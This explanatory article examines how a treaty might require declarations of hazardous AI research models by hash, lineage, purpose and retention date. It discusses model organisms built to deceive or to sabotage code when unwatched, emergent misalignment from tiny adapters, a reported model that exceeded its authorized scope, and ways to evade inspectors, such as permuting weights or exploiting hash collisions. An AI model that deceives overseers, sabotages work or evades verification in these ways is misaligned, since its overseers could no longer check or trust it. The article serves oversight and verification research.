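# International declarations of hazardous AI research models by hash, lineage and purpose

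## What is a hazardous AI research artifact, and why declare it?

AI safety researchers sometimes build models that nobody should deploy. They train a model to deceive so they can study deception, or remove its safeguards to measure what it can do. The resulting files are research artifacts, a term that covers weights, adapters, checkpoints and datasets from AI research. Some would be dangerous if other people obtained them. An international agreement on AI could require states or laboratories to report each hazardous artifact to an inspectorate, an international body that receives and checks such reports. The report, called a declaration, would identify the artifact by its hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. It would also give the artifact's lineage (the chain of models and training steps it came from), its training data, its purpose, its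 holders and the date until which they may keep it.

No agreement in force requires these declarations, and nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for them. The closest text is a draft treaty on superintelligence that no state has adopted. Much of what follows therefore draws on related fields such as cryptography, model forensics and the history of arms control.

### What the files are

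A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Whoever holds the finished weights can run or change the model without its maker's permission. The files are easy to carry, since a model with 14 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 28 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

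Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. One training run can leave dozens of checkpoints, so a laboratory that says it holds "one model" may well hold many versions of it. The late checkpoints are nearly as capable as the final model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the first training used. Here, "base model" means any model that a developer fine-tunes, though engineers often reserve the term for one that has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a new file as large as the old one. An adapter is a much smaller file that stores only a correction, which the software adds to the unchanged base model when loading it.

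The simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, corrects one table of weights using two lists of numbers, a and b. The weight in row i and column j changes by s × bᵢ × aⱼ, where s is a fixed scaling factor, so the file needs to hold little more than the two lists. Ed Turner and Anna Soligo, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained such an adapter on a single table in layer 24 of the 48-layer Qwen-14B, a model whose weights anyone can download. That table has 5,120 rows and 13,824 columns, or about 71 million entries. The adapter needs only 18,944 numbers, about 38 kilobytes, yet it made the model behave badly across a wide range of subjects. The adapter does nothing on its own, but it is small enough to email, and anyone who receives it can apply it to the public base model to produce a hazardous one.

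Distillation is even harder to trace. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another without copying its weights, so the new model can differ from its teacher in size and design while picking up much of the teacher's behaviour.

### Kinds of hazardous artifact

Biologists breed mice with a disease to study it. Similarly, a model organism in AI is a model that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait so they can study it. In 2023, alignment researchers argued for building such models. They had almost no strong evidence about whether a model would trick its training process or its operators, partly because such a failure requires several abilities at the same time. They proposed producing each ability deliberately, combining them in one model, and using it as a test bed, since a method for catching deception is hard to trust until it has caught a model known to deceive. They also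 hoped that working demonstrations would help laboratories and governments coordinate.

The proposal contained a trade-off that matters for declarations. A model that behaves badly because of heavy-handed instructions shows only that the behaviour is possible. A model that develops the behaviour under realistic training is better evidence of the real risk, but it is probably also more dangerous to lose. The models most useful for research will therefore tend to be the most hazardous.

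The adapter described above belongs to a family of model organisms from 2025. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code could make it malicious in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. But their best model with public weights gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. Turner and Soligo instead fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Their models reached 40% misaligned answers and were coherent 99% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is small by current standards. The single rank-1 adapter produced between 9.5% and 21.5% misaligned answers, depending on the dataset. Turner and Soligo released the models, code and data publicly.

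Readers of their post raised two objections that a treaty drafter would have to settle. One reader doubted that the models were broadly misaligned, arguing that it is a short step from bad medical advice to bad advice on other matters. An author replied that this depended on what one means by "broad". The percentages come from eight open-ended questions and an AI judge that scores each answer for alignment and coherence, with a cut-off on each scale. With different questions or cut-offs, the same file could fall on either side of a legal definition. A dataset can also be a hazardous artifact before anyone has trained on it. Another reader objected that the datasets were online as plain text, where automated collectors of training data might pick them up for a future model. The team agreed that the fix was easy and compressed the files.

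Laboratories also keep models without safeguards to use in testing. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a pathogen mostly measures the refusals. To measure the model's underlying capabilities, the laboratory tests a version that was not trained to refuse. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes such "helpful-only" versions among the models the company tested for dangerous capabilities. A helpful-only version of a leading model is more worrying than most model organisms because it has the leading model's full ability and does what its user asks. A model organism with half a billion weights can do little harm, even if it tends to give bad advice.

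A worst-case fine-tune goes further, because researchers add dangerous skills on purpose. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested what a capable attacker could make of the gpt-oss models before the company released their weights in August 2025. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. The resulting models still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields, and this finding helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights. The experiment was sensible, but it required OpenAI to make the kind of model it feared someone else would make.

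GPT-6.1 Astra fits none of these descriptions. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI reportedly kept it for further training. The model was built as a product, so a treaty that covered only models made for hazardous research would miss it. Covering every model with a hazardous trait seems better, since the danger of a stolen file does not depend on why its maker trained it, but the list would be much longer because it would include a good part of each laboratory's unfinished work.

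### What a declaration adds

Suppose an inspector finds a model fine-tuned to break into the control systems of power stations. A defensive team could have made it to learn how dangerous such a model would be, or a state could have made it to use in an attack. The weights might be identical in both cases, so the inspector may not be able to tell from them alone why the model was made.

A duty to declare changes what inspectors can infer from finding such a file. In an example with invented figures, inspectors arrive at a site believing the odds are 1 to 100 that it houses a prohibited programme, and they find one. Honest laboratories and cheats hold such files equally often, but honest ones fail to declare 2% of them and cheats fail to declare 90%. An undeclared file is therefore 45 times more likely at a cheat's site than at an honest one, so finding one raises the odds to 45 to 100, a probability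 of about 31%. Finding a declared file lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%.

The arithmetic depends heavily on how well honest laboratories keep records. If they forget to declare a fifth of their files instead of a fiftieth, finding the same undeclared file raises the probability to only 4%. Vague definitions weaken the evidence in the same way, because a laboratory that cannot tell what counts as hazardous will innocently leave files out. A cheat can also declare the file as defensive research, and it is difficult to judge intent from a set of weights.

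An inspectorate has to check that a declaration is correct, meaning everything in it is as described, and complete, meaning nothing that should have been declared is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, judges states' nuclear declarations by the same two standards. If a laboratory holds thirteen hazardous artifacts and declares only twelve, all accurately described, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Listing all thirteen but giving a false purpose for one would make the declaration complete but incorrect. Inspectors can test correctness by checking every item on the list, or a sample of them. Completeness is harder to test because the list doesn't show what was left off, so inspectors have to search buildings, computers and records for undeclared artifacts that may not exist.

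The declarer, whether a state or a laboratory, wants to continue legitimate research and reveal as little as possible. The inspectorate needs enough detail and access to detect a false declaration. A rival state wants assurance that the declarer is not building something prohibited, but it would also like to learn how good the declarer's models are and where the dangerous ones are kept. Any field in the declaration that helps the inspectorate might also help the rival.

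### Where diplomacy stands

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quoted the two governments' wordings, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither passage mentions an inventory of models. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give the other.

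A declaration lists what a laboratory holds before anything has gone wrong, while a government sends an incident notice afterwards. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Declaring hazardous artifacts would require much the same steps. Triolo also thought that the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. In the same report, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution included accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research among the incidents the channel might cover, and an escaped model organism would clearly qualify.

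Some Chinese commentary was more ambitious. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November round to cover which events each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a side fails to report. A declaration regime would have to answer similar questions. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, carried the piece as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

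The November meetings produced much less. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, had said beforehand that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings, who called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the incident channel was still not running in the days before the summit, according to To Thema Online's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*.

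Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, citing Reuters). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The reported agreement falls far short of a list of files that foreign inspectors may check. Trump has also said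 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The dialogue had a separate date. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing for it through their existing trade consultations. Reports from earlier that week don't mention an agreed definition of an incident or indicate that research models were on the agenda.

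## What would a declaration contain?

The specimen record below is invented, since no official form exists. In it, Laboratory A has fine-tuned an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The base model has 70 billion parameters. The laboratory used 10 million tokens, or word fragments, of fine-tuning data to teach the model to slip errors into computer code whenever nobody seemed likely to check.

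| Field | Specimen entry (invented) | Question it answers for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One each for the adapter, the merged copy and the dataset | Is this file the one on the list? |
| Format and size | Adapter, 0.4 GB; merged copy, 140 GB; both at two bytes per weight | What should we look for on the disks? |
| Base model | A public 70-billion-parameter model, with its version number and hash | How capable is the artifact, and what does it need in order to run? |
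| Training data and origin | 20,000 conversations, 10 million tokens, written by another model for this experiment | What did the model learn, and could someone make it again? |
| Purpose | To test whether reviewers and monitoring software catch sabotaged code | Why does the laboratory need it? |
| Holders and sites | Laboratory A, one site: adapter and merged copy. University B, one site: adapter only | Where are the copies, and who answers for them? |
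| Security measures | Encrypted disks, no internet connection, six named users | Who else could take it or run it? |
| Retention date | Holders delete all copies by 30 June 2027 | When should it be gone? |

### What each field is for

The hash ties the record to one exact file. Inspectors can hash a file they find and check whether the result is on the list. A merged copy is the base model with the adapter's correction added. It behaves as the adapter and base model do together, but it is a different file with a different hash, so the record needs the hashes of both the adapter and the merged copy.

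Inspectors can use the declared format and size to decide what to search for. The merged copy has seventy billion weights at two bytes each, so it takes up 140 GB. The adapter stores sixteen pairs of lists for each table of weights, compared with one pair for a rank-1 adapter. For a typical 70-billion-parameter design, that is about 207 million numbers, or 0.4 GB. An inspector who searches only for very large files will find the merged copy and miss the adapter.

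The base model gives a rough idea of how capable the specimen is. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens can change a model's behaviour and sharpen some of its skills, but the base model could already do most of what the specimen does before Laboratory A changed it. The entry also shows whether a thief who has the adapter would still need to steal the base model. In this case they would not, because the base model is public.

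The dataset gets its own hash in the specimen because a laboratory that deletes the weights but keeps the conversations, perhaps 40 megabytes of text, can train an equivalent model within the hour. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes 6 × weights × tokens arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the specimen that is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of its rated speed, would finish in about 22 minutes. If another hazardous model wrote the conversations, a case of distillation, that model belongs to the specimen's lineage.

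A useful purpose entry names the harmful trait, the test used to measure it, and an experiment that inspectors can ask to see. "Deception research" would be too vague, since it fits almost any model organism.

A declaration would list the model's holders and sites so that inspectors know where to go and whom to question. The agreement would have to settle whether a nightly backup counts as a copy. The declaration would also describe the security measures that keep the model from anyone who is not a declared holder. For example, a file has fewer ways to get out of a disconnected machine with six named users than out of a shared server.

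Once the retention date passes, inspectors would no longer have to judge whether the experiment justified keeping the model. They would still have to do so on 29 June 2027, but any copy they found on 1 July would be a breach unless the laboratory had obtained an extension.

### Duties that begin at release

Most existing reporting duties begin when a developer releases a model, but developers of hazardous research models usually intend never to release them. The existing form closest to the specimen is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. It has fields for evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash, and for the names of any marketed models the developer built the new one from. Developers also enter the parameter count, the types of data source, the training computation and the intended uses. They must provide the hash only "where available", and regulators see the entries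 only if they ask.

The form belongs to a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place a model on the market, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws. They keep old versions of the documentation for ten years, but the form has no field for how long they keep the model. If someone fine-tunes another company's model and becomes responsible for the result, they document only the modification. The law firm AKD notes in its *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Act's rules for these models do not apply to a provider's own model in purely internal use, so long as the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model organism on a disconnected machine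 would normally be exempt. The 21 signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta or DeepSeek, whose open weights researchers often use as base models.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, covers slightly more of their internal work. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the state in writing. Neither document has to list individual models. The law requires a report on a particular model only when the developer deploys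 it, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

Its incident rules leave a similar gap. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can trigger a report, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, which is how researchers use a model organism. Theft of weights is a critical safety incident in its own right only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company could lose a copy of its best model that had no safeguards and have nothing to report under that clause until someone was hurt.

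Academics and policy researchers proposed model registries before either of these texts was final. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wanted developers to tell governments in confidence about the size, training methods, data and known capabilities of models slightly beyond GPT-4. Developers would keep the weights and data files. China already had a registry for certain algorithms. Providers had to file their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, according to a review by Convergence Analysis (2024), an AI policy research group.

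McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed proposal in *AI Model Registries*. They acknowledged that a model could do harm before release, for instance if its weights leaked or its developers lost control of it during testing. They still chose release as the trigger for registration, because laboratories train many models that they never deploy, and early entries would be unreliable and burdensome. This is a good objection to declaring every experiment, but it is weaker against a duty limited to hazardous artifacts, because their makers generally know what they set out to build.

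### Duties that begin with training

The size of a training run is the other common trigger. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses it. The draft is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants states to stop the development of superintelligence. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³. States must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before it starts. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency neither replies nor extends its review within 30 days.

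The agency can also request checkpoints, including the finished model. It could then hash and test the weights itself, but doing this for hazardous research models would give it the world's most dangerous collection of them. A declaration by hash leaves the weights where they are, so it is closer to the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors wanted.

Article IV allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, if two thirds of the agency's council agree. An exception can permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the agency will approve smaller ones. Researchers could get permission to train a larger hazardous model this way, but the draft creates no standing list of the resulting models.

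It does create such a list for chips. Under Article V, each state registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, giving the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. The state updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction. Each of these rules could be adapted for models, with a hash in place of the serial number and a notice whenever an artifact gets a new holder. Unlike a chip, however, a model can be copied to a new site and still remain at the old one.

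President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) briefly required companies in the United States to report the "ownership and possession" of the weights of powerful models with dangerous uses, and the measures protecting those weights. Companies had to report continuously, whether or not they released the model. The order's definition of such models included those that could evade human oversight through deception, but its interim threshold limited reporting to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

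Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that he signed a new one on 2 June 2026, under which developers can volunteer their most advanced models for government review 30 days before release. That timing can't be applied to a model its developer never plans to release.

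*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers describe current and upcoming training runs to governments and write documentation for models still under development. The table compares this framework with the other texts that cover models inside a laboratory before release, assuming a model large enough for each text to apply.

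| Field | MIRI draft treaty | US order of 2023, revoked | Kolt and colleagues | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No, but the agency could compute one from a checkpoint | No | No | No |
| Format and size | Only through code or a checkpoint | No | Architecture | No |
| Base model | Only through training code | No | Only through the description of training | No |
| Training data and origin | Supervised access to all data | No specific duty | Collection and filtering | No |
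| Purpose | No | No | Intended uses | No |
| Holders and sites | No | Ownership and possession | No | No |
| Security measures | No | Yes | Yes | General practices, not model by model |
| Retention date | No | No | No | No |

None of these texts requires a hash or a deletion date for an unreleased model. Only the revoked order required companies to say who possessed the weights. Kolt and colleagues' "intended uses" comes closest to a research purpose, but an entry such as "writing software" would satisfy it without explaining the reason for creating a model that sabotages software.

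### What counts as one artifact?

The specimen record lists two weight files, but Laboratory A would probably have produced hundreds. If each training step used 32,768 tokens, the run took about 305 steps. Saving the adapter after every step would leave 305 files, each with its own hash, totalling about 126 GB. Ten runs with slightly different settings would leave more than 3,000 files. A complete list would be too long for almost anyone to read.

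McKernon and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by grouping models into families. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 at least fifty models shared the name. They noted that the US drug regulator lets a manufacturer register several strengths of the same medicine together. In their registry, an entry describes the most capable members of a family. A new version needs its own full entry if it exceeds them by about 20% in size, training computation or amount of data. Otherwise the developer usually reports only its name, and checks the family's entry twice a year.

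This rule would miss the specimen even if Laboratory A released it. The adapter adds 0.3% to the model's size. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a recent model, the fine-tuning added less than a millionth to its training data and computation. A dangerous new ability could also trigger a full entry, but McKernon and colleagues conceded that reliable tests for this did not yet exist. Grouping models into families works for products because regulators usually care about the strongest version, but the hazard in a model organism can come from a change too small to affect any measure of size.

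The training run would be a better unit to declare. Each run would get one record, with a hash for every file that the laboratory keeps. A new base model, dataset or purpose would require a new record. To keep the list short, the agreement could exempt checkpoints that the laboratory deletes within, say, fourteen days and never moves off the original machine. A laboratory could evade this rule by deleting the model every thirteen days and retraining it in 22 minutes. The exemption should therefore not cover the dataset, which the laboratory would declare as soon as it started training.

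Fixed reporting dates also work poorly for short runs. If a register were updated every 90 days, a laboratory could make an artifact, send it to three partners and delete its own copy between updates. Records would need updating after each transfer, deletion or similar event. Requiring prior approval would work even less well, since few researchers would wait 30 days to run a 22-minute experiment.

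### Where could the threshold lie?

The specimen's fine-tuning used about 1/2,400 of the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires a report. Laboratory A could train on more than 23 billion tokens before reaching that threshold. The laboratory's eight-chip server is half the size of the largest cluster that can stay outside the chip register, so the agency might not know about the run or the machine.

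MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for low limits on training compute because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. It notes that some strong models were only slightly above its 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a limit can stop a developer from building a powerful new model, but it does little about small changes to an existing one. Lowering it to 10¹⁸ FLOP would also cover ordinary commercial fine-tuning, such as a company training a chatbot on its returns policy.

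SB 53 has a better way of counting, which adds the computation used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the specimen's total is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it from the base model. That is far below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a treaty could set its threshold for the total at 10²⁴. The treaty would then cover the specimen but not a model organism with half a billion weights and the same amount of training data, which would total 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. This seems about right, given how little harm such a small model can do.

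If total computation were the only criterion, every harmless fine-tune of the same base model would need a declaration, so the second condition has to concern the hazard. McKernon and colleagues' registry lowers its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on fields such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, or shown to lower the barriers in them. Deception is not on their list. For research models, the condition could be that the developer deliberately gave the model a harmful trait or removed its safeguards, or that tests found a harmful trait the developer did not intend. The last part would cover a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI built as a product. It would also give laboratories a reason not to test their models, so the agreement would have to require a minimum set of tests.

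Distillation can also keep a model's compute count low. A model with 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of a hazardous model's output has a total of only 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, because the total excludes the teacher's training. One remedy would be to require declaration of any model, whatever its size, that was trained mainly on the output of a declared artifact.

Any fixed threshold would also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model two years later with a sixth to an eighth of the computation. The MIRI draft lets the head of the agency change its thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change can last up to 30 days without the council's approval. A threshold for research models would need a similar provision.

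Published artifacts need their own rule. The 14-billion-parameter model organisms that Turner and Soligo released would probably fall just above a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody could list everyone who has downloaded them or set a date for their deletion. The declaration should therefore omit the holder and retention fields for such files. A hash and a description would still be useful, because inspectors who found a copy could recognise it as public and need not investigate further.

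## What does a hash of model weights prove?

If inspectors find a 140 GB file at Laboratory A and its hash matches the one in the declaration, the file is the declared one, bit for bit. How much a match proves depends on how hard it is to fake and how easily the same model can be stored in a different file.

### How a hash function works

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, or 32 bytes. It pads the file to a multiple of 64 bytes, then mixes the first 64-byte block with a fixed starting value to get 32 bytes. It mixes those 32 bytes with the second block to get another 32, and repeats this to the end of the file. The final 32-byte result is the hash. The specimen's merged copy takes about 2.2 billion steps. Each step uses the result of the previous one, so a changed bit near the start affects everything after it.

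Anyone can compute a file's hash, but it should be infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash. This property is called preimage resistance. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, although such pairs must exist because there are more possible files than hashes.

A brute-force attacker tries files until something works. With a hash of n bits, matching a given hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts, and finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same hash, takes about 2^(n/2) (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*). A collision takes fewer attempts because the attacker can compare every file with every other. Among k files there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a match becomes likely once k is around 2^(n/2). For SHA-256,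 finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, attempts, which would take about 11 billion years at 10²¹ attempts a second. Matching a given hash would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts.

A laboratory that plans to cheat before it declares a model needs only the easier attack, which is to create two files with the same hash. It could prepare a harmless model and a hazardous one that share a hash, declare the harmless one, show it to inspectors and use the other. A laboratory that decided to cheat after declaring would have to match an existing hash, which is harder. Researchers have already used the easier attack against SHA-1, an older hash function, to make two different PDF documents with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues note that cryptographers had expected this for many years. A treaty should therefore exclude SHA-1.

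### Hashing a model in pieces

A large model usually comes as a folder. The merged copy might have thirty files of weights, plus small files for its settings and for splitting text into tokens. The laboratory can hash each file, list the names and hashes in a text called a manifest, and then hash the manifest. Changing, removing or renaming any file changes the manifest and therefore its hash. Kliukovkin's study of how models get from storage to the servers that run them, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), recommends this over hashing the files joined end to end, which is poorly defined for a folder.

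A Merkle tree also lets inspectors check a small part of a file. Laboratory A cuts the 140 GB copy into pieces of 64 MB, which gives 2,187 full pieces and a half-sized one, and hashes each. These 2,188 hashes are the leaves of the tree. The laboratory then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, adding a filler whenever the number is odd, and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains. The first round leaves 1,094 hashes, the second leaves 547, and the twelfth leaves one, called the root, which the laboratory puts in the declaration.

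To prove that one piece belongs to the declared copy, the laboratory hands over the piece and twelve neighbouring hashes, one from each level of the tree. The inspector hashes the piece, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the declared root, the piece is genuine. The twelve hashes take up 12 × 32 = 384 bytes, and the inspector sees only 64 MB of the 140 GB of weights.

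Checking a few random pieces is enough to catch a laboratory that has substituted an unrelated model, because practically every piece will differ. Small edits are much harder to catch. Merging the rank-1 adapter that Turner and Soligo trained into its 28 GB base model changes a single table of about 142 MB, which would lie in three or four of the model's 438 pieces. If it lay in three, inspectors who checked 100 random pieces would have only a 54% chance of checking any of the changed ones.

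It is better to hash the whole file whenever the laboratory allows it, and doing so takes little time. When Kliukovkin timed this on a 140 GB artifact, hashing it during a download added less than 0.1% to the time, while reading it again afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, mostly because of disk speed.

Merkle trees also let a computer hash many pieces at the same time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) used this to hash models in the memory of the graphics chips that run them, up to 269 times faster than with a conventional processor. This would help inspectors check which model is running as well as which file is on the disk. However, *Sentry* assumes that whoever runs the check is honest. A laboratory under suspicion could alter the checking software, so inspectors would need to control it.

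### What a match leaves open

A file can match a declared hash without being a working model. Kliukovkin's 140 GB artifact was almost entirely random filler, and it hashed as well as real weights would have. A laboratory could fill its declaration with hashes of junk files, and inspectors would find out only by asking for the files and running them.

A match also gives no evidence that the model is dangerous. Two models that differ by one bit have unrelated hashes, so nobody can infer a model's behaviour from its hash. A match doesn't show that the file is the only copy, either. If University B had secretly received the merged copy as well as the adapter, Laboratory A's copy would still match.

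If the inspectorate receives a file's hash on 10 March, the laboratory must have had the file by then, but it could have made it years earlier. The inspectorate can, however, establish that a commitment is recent. A commitment is a published value that binds the laboratory to a statement without yet revealing it. On 1 March the inspectorate sends the laboratory a long random number. The laboratory hashes the number together with its declaration and sends back the result by 10 March. Nobody could have guessed the number beforehand, so the laboratory must have computed the result between those dates. For this reason, Philippe and colleagues include a random number from an outside party in their scheme for North Korea, which would commit the country to a full list of its nuclear sites before it reveals any of them.

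This still doesn't show that the laboratory has the model. The declaration contains the file's hash, so the laboratory could answer after deleting the file. It would need the weights if the inspectorate asked it to hash the random number followed by all 140 GB. The number has to come first because otherwise the laboratory could hash the weights once, save the short intermediate result, delete the weights and add any new number later. Inspectors also need access to the file to check the answer, since they can't compute it from the old hash.

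Dated commitments are more useful when each one contains the hash of the one before. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead, with a new entry whenever its holder moves, repairs or dismantles it. Every entry includes the Merkle root of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the root recorded in the next. A model could have a similar passport. If Laboratory A failed to record that it had sent the adapter to University B, it could not later insert a backdated entry.

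### One model, many files

The specimen already has two weight hashes, one for the adapter and one for the merged copy, and the laboratory can easily make more. Flipping the last bit of one weight changes the hash but makes no practical difference to the model's behavior. Storing each weight in four bytes instead of two can preserve every value exactly, but it doubles the file to 280 GB and also changes the hash.

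It can also shuffle the model. Take a network with two layers:

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of weights that the network adds, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out of σ are the hidden units. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the hidden units in a different order. Its transpose Pᵀ puts them back, so PᵀP = I, the matrix that changes nothing. Because σ acts on each number separately, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). Therefore

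(W₂Pᵀ)σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x)

The new file contains PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ, which are the old numbers in a different order. For example, suppose σ replaces negative numbers with zero. One hidden unit computes σ(x) and has an output weight of 3, and another computes σ(2x − 1) and has an output weight of 5. For x = 2, the network outputs 3 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 21. With the units swapped, it outputs 5 × 3 + 3 × 2, which is also 21.

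A layer's h different hidden units can be arranged in h! orders. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 28,672 hidden units in each layer, so the number of equivalent files from shuffling just one layer has more than 115,000 digits. Real layers are somewhat more complicated than this network, but reordering still works if the laboratory reorders all the connected tables together. The outputs may differ in their last digits, because computers round sums differently when the terms are added in another order.

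A laboratory could shuffle a 140 GB model in minutes, and its hash would no longer match any in the declaration. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that inspectors have found a different model. They would need to compare the weights directly, for instance with the free toolkit described in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), which looks for patterns that survive fine-tuning.

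Honest laboratories will also produce mismatched hashes by accident. Engineers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper machines. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, using the same software version and recipe. The two computers produced different files in three of the four formats tested. One computer had combined a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds slightly differently and changed some of the stored weights. The quality was almost identical. The two versions of one format scored 10.744 and 10.750 on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Changing one setting used to build the software made the files match in all four formats.

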